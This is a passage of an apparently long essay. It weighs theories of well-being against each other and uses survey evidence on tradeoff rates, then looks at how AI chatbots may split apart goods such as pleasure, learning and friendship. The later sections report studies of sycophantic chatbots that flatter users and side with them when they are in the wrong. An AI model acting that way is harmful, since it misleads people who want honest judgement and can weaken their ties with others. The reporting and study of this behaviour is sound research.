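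The approach can also avoid the contradiction about Clara and Tom, because it leaves them unranked if an admitted theorist thinks Tom is better off. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, would rather keep part of dominance between people and argues that a theory of fairness makes this possible.

### How many pairs get ranked

If a rule leaves nearly every pair of options unranked, it gives little guidance. We can estimate how often dominance applies by drawing two options at random and supposing that the goods vary independently. One option will have more of the first good. For it to dominate, it must also have more of each of the others, and the chance of that is one half for each. With m goods, the probability that one option dominates the other is therefore

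(1/2)^(m − 1) = 2^(1 − m)

| Number of goods | Goods independent | Correlation of 0.5 between every two goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 20% |

With nine independent goods, as many as Taylor's markers, dominance would rank about one pair of options in 256. The right-hand column assumes that the amounts of each good follow a bell curve and that the goods tend to occur together, as health, income and friendship often do. An option with more of one good is then likely to have more of the others, so dominance ranks one pair in five.

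Limits on the weights allow even more pairs to be ranked. Suppose the differences between options in the four goods of the earlier example follow independent bell curves of equal width. Then the hedonist and the list theorist disagree about only 15% of random pairs, and all three theorists agree about 84%, while dominance ranks only 12.5%. Similarly, a list theorist who knows only that a unit of knowledge is worth between 2 and 4 units of entertainment can rank about 93% of random pairs that differ in those two goods. The theorists' weights are invented, so the 84% only illustrates how much agreement would remain if weights differed moderately.

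But few people choose between random options. On a fixed budget, spending more on one good leaves less for the others, so the goods become negatively correlated. With two goods and a correlation of −0.5, dominance ranks only a third of pairs. If someone fills all ten free evenings with films and lectures, an extra evening of films means one fewer of lectures. Dominance then ranks no pairs, and the hedonist and the list theorist rank every pair of programmes in opposite orders.

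### Choosing among unranked options

A person with ten free evenings still has to choose how to spend them. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Ten films and ten lectures are both maximal under the intersection approach, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other on every theory.

Sen thinks choosing a maximal option is fully rational. He imagines Ashraf, who can prevent terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to rank the two. He can still rule out any plan that would let all of Iraq be destroyed, and then prevent either of the other disasters. Sen calls incompleteness "assertive" if it would remain after all the reasoning was done, and "tentative" if more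 information or thought might remove it.

Philosophers may or may not one day establish which theory of well-being is true, but people have to act in the meantime. Sen compares their position to that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One stack may well have been larger, but eating from either would have been much better than starving.

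Maximality can be too permissive, though. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, the philosopher Ryan Doody gives the example of three desserts. One is the most delicious, another is the healthiest, and a third is slightly healthier than the delicious one and slightly more delicious than the healthy one. Someone who cares about health and taste can't say that either of the others is better than the third dessert overall, but no way of weighing health against taste would put it first. The same can happen with three programmes of evenings:

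| | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten films | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten lectures | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Two lectures and five films | 12 | 14 | 11 |

If these are the only programmes, the mixed one is maximal, because the list theorist prefers it to ten films and the hedonist prefers it to ten lectures. But none of the three theorists would choose it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, which permits an option only if it comes first in at least one acceptable ranking. This test excludes the mixed programme and permits the other two.

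Tossing a coin between ten films and ten lectures gives average scores of 15, 20 and 20, so all three theorists would prefer the toss to the mixed programme. A coin toss also favours neither theory, which makes it a reasonable last resort. But it ignores any other reason to choose one option, such as the wishes of the person who will spend their evenings there.

Asking that person is usually better. If she may choose only among options that pass Levi's test, she can't pick one that every theorist considers worse than another. Her tradeoff rates then matter only where the theorists disagree. A hedonist may think she chooses badly, but will have less reason to object than if her preferences decided everything. Some people won't have an answer, as the Dutch survey found.

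A more cautious rule is to keep things as they are unless every theorist approves of a change. Someone who follows it can make any number of changes and will always end up better off on every theory. But the rule can also block improvements, as these two swaps show:

| | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 unit of knowledge, gain 2 of entertainment | +3 | +2 | −1 |
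| Gain 2 units of knowledge, lose 2 of entertainment | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| *Both swaps* | +1 | +2 | +3 |

An official who considered the swaps separately would reject both, because the list theorist objects to one and the hedonist to the other. Together, the swaps provide an extra unit of knowledge without any loss. The cautious rule therefore works better when officials consider packages of reforms, although large packages are harder to design and assess. The rule also gives no guidance when a government must spend new money on either clinics or schools, since neither use is the status quo.

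### Taking the sugar

Unranked options create another problem when people don't know what their choices will lead to. Hare (2010) raises it in *Take the sugar* for preferences like those between the clarinettist's career and the lawyer's. Doody presents Hare's puzzle with two holidays. You have no preference between a ski trip and a beach trip, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. A fair coin decides which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to the larger box.

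| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski trip and $1 | Beach trip and $1 |
| Regular box | Beach trip | Ski trip |

A simple argument for taking the larger box is that both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one also gives you a dollar. But if you knew how the coin had landed, you would be choosing between one holiday with a dollar and the other without, and you would have no preference.

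Hare calls the view that you must take the larger box Prospectism. On this view, you should consider every complete ranking that fits the preferences you have, and prefer an option if it has the higher expected value on all of them. The larger box is better by the value of the dollar on every such ranking, however the holidays compare. On the rival view, Deferentialism, you may adopt the attitude you would have if you knew all the facts, so you may take either box. According to a review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers the question open but leans towards Prospectism, because you have some reason to take the larger box and none to take the other.

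Prospectism is close to the intersection approach if each theory of well-being is treated as one of the complete rankings. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two swaps in the earlier table a person gets. The hedonist expects an average gain of 0.5, the desire theorist 1, and the list theorist 1.5. All three would accept the gamble, though neither swap is an improvement according to every theory.

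Some philosophers object that if an option can't turn out worse than any alternative, choosing it must be permissible. The regular box meets this condition, since you would never prefer what is in the larger one. Doody thinks this objection would be convincing if the two boxes always held equally good prizes, but that having no preference between two holidays is different from thinking them equally good.

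Doody's stronger objection is that Prospectism can require an option that is never better than the alternative and might be worse. We can adapt the gamble to show this. A bag contains eleven balls. Five lead to the first swap, five lead to the second, and one takes a unit of entertainment from the person. The three theorists still expect average gains of about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3. But they disagree about whether the result of each of the first ten balls is better or worse than refusing, and they all consider the result of the eleventh worse. Doody thinks that someone who knows this has a compelling reason to refuse.

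This objection is less convincing for theories of well-being than for holidays. If one of the three theories is true, an adviser who knew which one, but not which ball would come out, would recommend the gamble whichever theory it was. An adviser who knew only which ball would come out could not recommend it in any of the eleven cases. A person who doesn't know which theory is true has good reason to follow the first adviser. Someone who agrees with Raz that some goods can't be compared doesn't have this reason, because on that view there may be no correct complete ranking to learn.

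Several recent results suggest that no solution will keep every principle people find plausible. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. The coin toss between the swaps violates this principle. With enough variety in the possible outcomes, incomplete preferences that satisfy it must violate the standard axiom of Independence, which implies that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble with a 50% chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with a 50% chance of B. The paper recommends giving up Independence. *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle to show that several other plausible requirements cannot all be satisfied.

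### Losing out one permitted choice at a time

Critics also object that a series of permitted choices can leave a person worse off according to every theory. Suppose someone has tickets for ten lectures, and a dealer offers nine films in exchange. The hedonist approves and the list theorist objects, so the options are unranked and she may accept. The dealer then offers nine lectures for the nine films. This time the list theorist approves and the hedonist objects, so she may accept again. She ends up with nine lectures instead of ten, which all three theorists consider a loss. With more trades like these, the dealer could reduce her to two.

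Philosophers call this a money pump. It is a weak one because the rule permits each exchange without requiring it. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, raises this problem for Hare's view and argues that we should reject a theory that permits choices a person knows will lead to a sure loss.

One reply is to use more of the information in the complete rankings. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines Hare's view by considering all the coherent completions of a person's preferences together, and claims to be immune to Peterson's argument. For example, if we rule out ties, there are six ways to rank the two holidays and their improved versions that put each improved holiday above the original. Five of them put the ski trip with a dollar above the plain beach trip. But choosing by counting rankings gives each one a weight, so people who adopted the intersection approach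 to avoid weighing theories against each other would still be weighing them.

A simpler reply is that the person could follow the unanimity rule and also refuse any option that every theorist ranks below one she could have kept. After exchanging ten lectures for nine films, she would turn down nine lectures. This stops the pump without any new weights. Her choice then depends on the past, since someone who had never owned the ten lecture tickets could accept the same nine lectures. Turning them down breaks no rule the theorists share, because they disagree about whether films or lectures are better for her, though it may seem irrational when the ten lectures are no longer available.

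If the person knows that both offers are coming, she doesn't need this extra rule. She can compare whole plans before she starts, and every theorist ranks making both exchanges below making neither.

Governments may find this harder than individuals do. One minister might close some clinics to pay for schools, and a successor with a different theory of well-being might close the schools to reopen the clinics. Each decision could be permissible, but if every change costs money, the country ends up with fewer clinics than it started with and no additional schools. To prevent this, the second minister would have to consider what the first gave up, even if she thought the first decision was a mistake.

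## How far measured tradeoff rates differ

Two ministers with different theories of well-being will undo each other's work only if their theories often favour different options. The weights for the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist were only examples, so real disagreements could be much larger or smaller. Economists have asked people both what would make them happier and what they would choose, and comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how far a hedonist's rates differ from a desire theorist's. The list theorist's weights don't depend on either answer, so these surveys can't measure them.

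### Happier with one, choosing the other

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues put 13 pairs of options to 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one pair, a job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows 6 hours. Most respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

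The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they didn't, they usually differed in the same direction. The table shows mismatches among the students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| A or B | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Work that interests them, or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep, or higher pay | 23% | 1% |
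| A more sociable college, or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Sleep, or socialising | 17% | 6% |
| More time, or more money | 14% | 5% |
| Visiting family, or saving the fare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple, or an orange | 3% | 2% |

The fruit question was a check on the method. Little besides enjoyment was at stake, and only 5% of answers failed to match, so carelessness can't explain most of the other mismatches. Seven of the 13 pairs set money against something else, such as sleep, friends or time. In all seven, more people favoured the money when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

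Answers about happiness come closest to a hedonist's ranking, but they are predictions, and a happy life may involve more than pleasure. Choices come closest to a desire theorist's ranking, but these were hypothetical, and people also choose things for other people's sake. Someone who flies home for Thanksgiving to please her parents may not be pursuing her own good. Some of the Denver patients were asked about life satisfaction instead of happiness, and 11% of their answers conflicted with their choices, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. A life-satisfaction theorist would therefore probably disagree with a desire theorist less often than a hedonist would.

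Only 7% of students said that any mismatches between their choices and what they expected to make them happier were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Asking the same person about both choice and happiness may have exaggerated the contrast. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

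Even when a person's two answers match, the tradeoff rates behind them may differ. Some of the Denver patients chose between a career that would leave a legacy and one that paid well, at three levels of pay. An average of 12% gave conflicting answers at each level, but 22% did so at one or more levels. The others may also have had two different rates, with no offer falling between them.

The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life, including sense of purpose, control over their lives and social status. Across all ten pairs they saw, one point of expected happiness predicted their choices about as strongly as four points of purpose. In the choice between interesting work and a practical career, one point of happiness matched fewer than two points of purpose. These comparisons hold only if students used every scale in the same way. Happiness therefore seems to be a better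 guide to what people want in small decisions than in large ones.

### Where medical students want to train

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), the same four economists studied a real decision, American medical students' ranking of the hospital programmes where they would like to train for three to seven years. A national matching system uses these rankings to assign places and gives students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. Students also have months to decide and plenty of advice, so their rankings are unusually good evidence of informed desires.

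The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after the students submitted their rankings. Each student rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on how happy and satisfied with life they expected to be there, and on where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated each programme's features, such as prestige, location and social life. The economists then estimated how much each feature contributed to the students' choices and to each measure of expected well-being.

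Dividing one estimate by another gives a tradeoff rate. The table shows roughly how many points of social life would make up for losing one point of each of the other features.

| Feature | Choice | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career prospects | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prestige | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
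| Location | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Based on their choices, students needed two points of social life to make up for losing one point of career prospects. Based on the happiness they expected, they needed only about a quarter of a point, so the two rates differ by a factor of about seven. Prestige strongly affected choices but had no measurable effect on expected happiness. The rates for a worthwhile life differ by a factor of less than one and a half.

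None of the nine features made a programme more attractive on one measure and less attractive on another, which fits Taylor's claim that people with different theories can accept the same markers. But for half of the features, the weight implied by happiness differed from the weight implied by choice by at least 99%. For the ladder, half of the weights differed from those implied by choice by at least 63%.

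A hedonist could object that happiness during training leaves out the happiness a good career brings later. The economists had also asked how happy students expected to be in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. They combined these predictions with happiness during training, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices, but the median difference fell only from 99% to 87%. The students may have predicted their happiness badly, but correcting their predictions might widen the difference. Benjamin cites an earlier study in which social life was more closely related to the happiness people later experienced than to the happiness they had expected.

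A desire theorist might not accept some of these choices as evidence of what was good for the students. About 17% of the students said that their submitted ranking was not their true order of preference, and many of them mentioned family or location. Excluding these students did not change the conclusions. A theorist who counts only desires about one's own life might also ignore the programme's appeal to a partner, but large differences over career prospects and prestige would remain. It is less clear how far the results apply to other people, because fewer than one in five of the students contacted completed the survey, and all were entering the same profession.

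Despite these differences in rates, when students expected to be happier at one of two programmes, they preferred that programme in 71% of cases. When they expected a higher ladder rating at one, they preferred it in 80% of cases. One reason for this agreement is that programmes that were good in one respect tended to be good in others. In 16% of pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on every feature, which is close to the earlier estimate for nine correlated goods.

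Agreement was also higher when one programme was much better than the other. The ladder matched students' choices in 78% of comparisons between their first and second preferences, and in 90% of those between their first and fourth.

### Giving up happiness for something else

Unlike either of these studies, *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) told people how happy they would be under each option, by describing whole lives. It asked people in Britain and the United States (nearly 13,000, according to a 2015 version of the paper) to consider lives that were high in some kind of happiness but low in income, physical health, family, career success or education. On average, people preferred every kind of happiness to every other attribute except health. They also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with life or finding it worthwhile.

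This is compatible with the finding that money counts for more in choices than in predictions of happiness, because most people can prefer happiness to money even though money affects some of their choices. In the American telephone survey, 81% of people thought the job with more sleep would make them happier, and most of them would also have chosen it. Only 7% of the whole sample expected to be happier with more sleep but would have taken the higher pay.

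The preference for happier lives is also weaker evidence for hedonism than it looks. Someone who chooses a happy life on a low income may still value income, just as someone who advises Boris to enter the experience machine may still value reality. The result for health is better evidence about hedonism, because a hedonist should choose the happier life however ill the person is. But some respondents may have doubted that someone in poor health could be so happy.

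People also differ in ways the averages don't show. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the research, reports that richer people generally preferred money to happiness. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. These people may value what they have more because they know what it is like, or they may prefer lives like their own. Either way, a desire theorist could not apply the same rate between health and happiness to everyone.

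### Who counts as worst off

Different measures can also lead a government to help different people. In *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, Decancq and Neumann (2014) applied five measures to 2010 German survey data on about 20,000 people: income, an index with common weights, life satisfaction, equivalent income, and a score that also reflects people's attitudes to risk. Fewer than 1% of people were in the bottom tenth on all five.

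If the measures had agreed completely, the figure would have been 10%. So fewer than one in ten of the people in the bottom tenth on any one measure were there on all the others. This is less extreme than it sounds, because few people would be in the bottom tenth on all five measures even if the measures were moderately correlated. If each measure followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about 0.6% of people would be.

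It is hard to say how much of this disagreement comes from theories of well-being. The index resembles an objective-list theory, but researchers chose its weights. Equivalent income and the risk-based score rely on people's preferences, so a desire theorist could accept either. These two measures can still rank people differently, because people who make the same tradeoffs may differ in how cautious they are about risk. Life satisfaction partly reflects what people expect from life, as with the contented worker and the disappointed graduate. None of the five directly measures pleasure, and no mainstream theorist thinks income is good in itself.

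Decancq and Neumann cite earlier studies that also found little overlap. One compared income, life satisfaction and equivalent income in Russia, and another compared four ways of identifying the poor in Peru and India. These results are a good reason for governments to choose a measure carefully, but they do not show that the theories' tradeoff rates differ as much, since people who make the same tradeoffs can still report different levels of satisfaction.

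### Which pairs of goods differ most

The residency study gives the most direct evidence about tradeoff rates, because it used the same students, ratings and statistical model for both choice and well-being. Comparing results from different methods can mislead, as the French survey of 2025 showed. Small differences in rates may also mean little if many people have no exact rate, as the Dutch survey of 2026 suggests. A sevenfold difference is harder to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain.

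Among the goods in these studies, the clearest differences arise when people give up sleep, free time, friends or interesting work for money, status or a better career. A desire theorist who relies on people's choices would approve of many such sacrifices that a hedonist would oppose. The two theorists disagree much less about tradeoffs between goods such as social life and a sense that life is worthwhile, because both goods contribute strongly to expected happiness.

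We can use the students' rates to estimate how often these differences would change a choice. Suppose one programme offers better career prospects and another a better social life, and they are otherwise alike. If the gaps in the two ratings follow independent bell curves of equal width, choice and expected happiness would favour different programmes in a little over half of such pairs. If the first programme instead made life seem more worthwhile, choice and expected happiness would disagree in about 9% of pairs. Real programmes vary in many ways at once, which is partly why the students' choices and expected happiness agreed as often as they did.

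These rates come from options that people already face, or similar ones. The medical students compared hospitals that had interviewed them, and all the programmes offered some social life and some career prospects. Someone who would accept slightly less time with friends for a slightly better career might refuse to give up friends altogether for any career.

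## Whether AI products separate goods that usually come together

The goods that theorists disagree about usually come together, so people seldom have to give up one entirely to get another. AI products could change this by supplying one good without the others.

### Earning one good through another

Pleasure, fulfilled desires and objective goods usually come together because people have to get one through another. Someone who wants to feel understood normally needs a friend who knows her well, and that takes a lot of talking and listening. A student has to solve an equation to enjoy having solved it. So people who want only the feeling end up with the friendship or the knowledge as well.

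A product can break this link by supplying the feeling directly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe how chatbots that affirm whatever users think give them the experience of being understood "without the work that produces it". That work includes explaining oneself, listening and taking the risk of opening up.

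Products can also give people a result they want without the steps it used to require. A student who wanted correct homework once had to learn the material. If a chatbot gives her the answers, her homework is correct but she hasn't learned the material, and she may not get the exam result she also wants.

Separating these goods doesn't always make the theories disagree. Suppose a chatbot makes someone's evening more pleasant and changes nothing else in her life. Since nothing else gets worse, a list theorist who counts pleasure as a good can approve as readily as a hedonist. The theories conflict when another good, such as friendship, declines. That can happen because the chatbot makes friends seem less worth the trouble, or just because she uses it at times when she would have seen them.

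Weaker correlations between goods would also leave more pairs of options unranked by dominance. If AI products reduced the correlation between two goods from 0.5 to zero, the share of random pairs left unranked would rise from a third to a half.

### Practice without learning

The clearest case comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students access to GPT-4 while they practised, then tested them without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran for four ninety-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school.

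KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports on a comparison of three groups of students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, one with a tutor-like version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and one without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

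To illustrate these percentages, suppose students without AI solved 20 practice problems and scored 60 on the test. The other two rows follow from the reported results.

| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 30 | 50 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 45 | 60 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". They got the answers they wanted that day but learned less. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how well they were learning, while teachers tended to dismiss its advantages.

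Solving practice problems also became a less reliable sign of learning. It is normally what Taylor calls an indicative marker of knowledge, because a student who gets the problems right has usually understood the method. With either chatbot, students could solve many more problems without knowing any more at the end.

A list theorist who values knowledge would say the ordinary chatbot made these students worse off in one respect. Hedonists and desire theorists might object too if the students needed the skill for an exam or a job. If the students will always have access to a chatbot, the theorists would disagree much as they did over the Portuguese lessons.

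The trial is unusually good evidence because the test measured what students could do rather than how they felt about it. It is also evidence that a chatbot's design matters, since both chatbots used GPT-4 but only the one that gave away answers reduced test scores.

### Advice that always agrees

Sycophancy means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

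In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

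Participants' friendships may have suffered, and it is unclear whether participants got what they wanted in return. They often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who wanted an impartial opinion and received flattery has a frustrated desire, even if she feels satisfied. A desire theorist could therefore object to sycophancy as strongly as a list theorist who values friendship. A hedonist might object too, if the unrepaired quarrel takes away more pleasure than the flattery brings.

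Cheng's experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the comparison chatbot criticised people and may have made them too hard on themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the critical chatbot's disapproval accounted for part of the difference Cheng found.

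In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation and more understood by the chatbot. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

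People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and they felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. But how other people compared with the chatbot seems to have changed. The neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

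So the trial gives a list theorist little reason to say that anyone lost a friendship. The loss it recorded was in how satisfying people found their friends, which also matters to a hedonist. A hedonist would have to subtract that loss from the good feeling after each conversation, and the two may roughly cancel, since the sycophantic group's overall emotional well-being did not differ from the other groups'. The list theorist would have a stronger complaint if people later stopped making the effort to see friends who now seemed disappointing, but three weeks is too short to find out whether they would.

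Many people prefer the sycophantic version even after trying alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Company from a chatbot

Among AI products, companion chatbots most resemble the experience machine because they can provide some of the feeling of having a friend without an actual friend. The evidence so far points to something less extreme than the thought experiment.

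*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with real people. If ChatGPT caused both changes, it reduced loneliness while also reducing the contact that usually relieves it. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group of non-users, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the results.

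The comparisons between versions are more informative, though the differences were small. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. These estimates are weaker evidence than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups, because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the version. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4.

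In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Pleasure and friendship seem to decline together while the desire for the product grows, which would worry both a hedonist and an objective list theorist. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because their month was going badly.

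In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendlier chatbot has different effects from a colder one. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from one that avoided any relationship with the user to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

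At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. But they became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which also left them more interested in having an AI companion in future.

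Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they were when conversations ended. They then sorted participants by how the two changed over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

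The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the most worrying group, but about a quarter of people would fall into this group even if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between chatbot versions is better evidence. Relationship-seeking chatbots put about one extra person in 23 into this group, and about one extra in 11 when the conversations were also personal. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to losing the chatbot soon.

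Desire theorists will disagree about whether satisfying a growing desire for a chatbot's company makes someone better off, as they do about Parfit's addictive drug. Those who count every desire must say that a chatbot improves people's lives by creating a desire for its company and always being available to satisfy it. Theorists who count only desires about one's life as a whole would say this only if the person wants a life with that much AI company.

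Relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood after conversations. This effect shrank over the month, but people continued to want the chatbots. The chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the estimate was precise enough to make even a small average benefit or harm unlikely. They also had no detectable effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, so there was no sign in the survey that they helped or harmed people's friendships.

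The topic mattered more. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The personal group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, and the politics group did better than that separate group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations displaced something more beneficial rather than directly causing harm. This explanation is tentative because the separate group was not randomly assigned.

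### Approval, regret and the feeling of speed

Trials can miss what people talk about when nobody assigns them a topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

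Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including the emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some of them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They got the messages they asked for but didn't speak for themselves, which they cared about more. Desire theorists who count only informed or considered desires would say that such a conversation fulfilled the less important desire.

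In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential nevertheless received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. These ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and they can't reflect later regret. The analysis also relied on Claude to classify the conversations. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a fairly lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

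A similar gap between impression and result can occur at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, using AI tools for only some of the tasks. They believed the tools had made them faster, but they took longer with them. A developer who wanted to finish sooner therefore thought she had got what she wanted when she had not, although one who enjoyed the work more and cared little about speed may have lost nothing.

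That result may not apply to newer tools. METR published a follow-up in February 2026 but warned that the developers who took part may have been unrepresentative and called its evidence "very weak", according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. The review also describes data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Some of these problems fall on colleagues, so they count against the tools without showing that the developers using them were worse off.

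### Products that keep the link

AI can also supply several goods at once. A chatbot that relieved someone's depression would reduce her suffering and give her something she badly wanted, and would probably make it easier for her to see friends and to work. She would be better off on every theory. The trials of companionship provide little evidence about such products, because they tested general-purpose chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues explicitly excluded AI designed for therapy. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness. That reduction would be a gain on every theory if people's friendships did not suffer.

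Tutoring has similar potential. A tutor that gives hints leaves some of the work to the student, so her progress and knowledge may rise together. In the Turkish trial, hints prevented the harm but produced no gain on the test. The students had only four sessions with an early AI tutor, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI tutors can improve learning.

In Kirk's trial, people found less friendly chatbots just as helpful as the relationship-seeking versions and liked them more as the month went on. A product that gives less immediate pleasure may therefore give nearly as much over time as a friendlier one, which would reduce the disagreement between the theories.

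### How common separation is

Whether an AI product separates these goods appears to depend heavily on its design. The ordinary chatbot lowered test scores, but the tutor did not. Sycophantic chatbots left people less satisfied with their friends than neutral chatbots did, and relationship-seeking chatbots produced more wanting than colder ones did. Each study compared versions of the same underlying model, so the differences came from how the model behaved.

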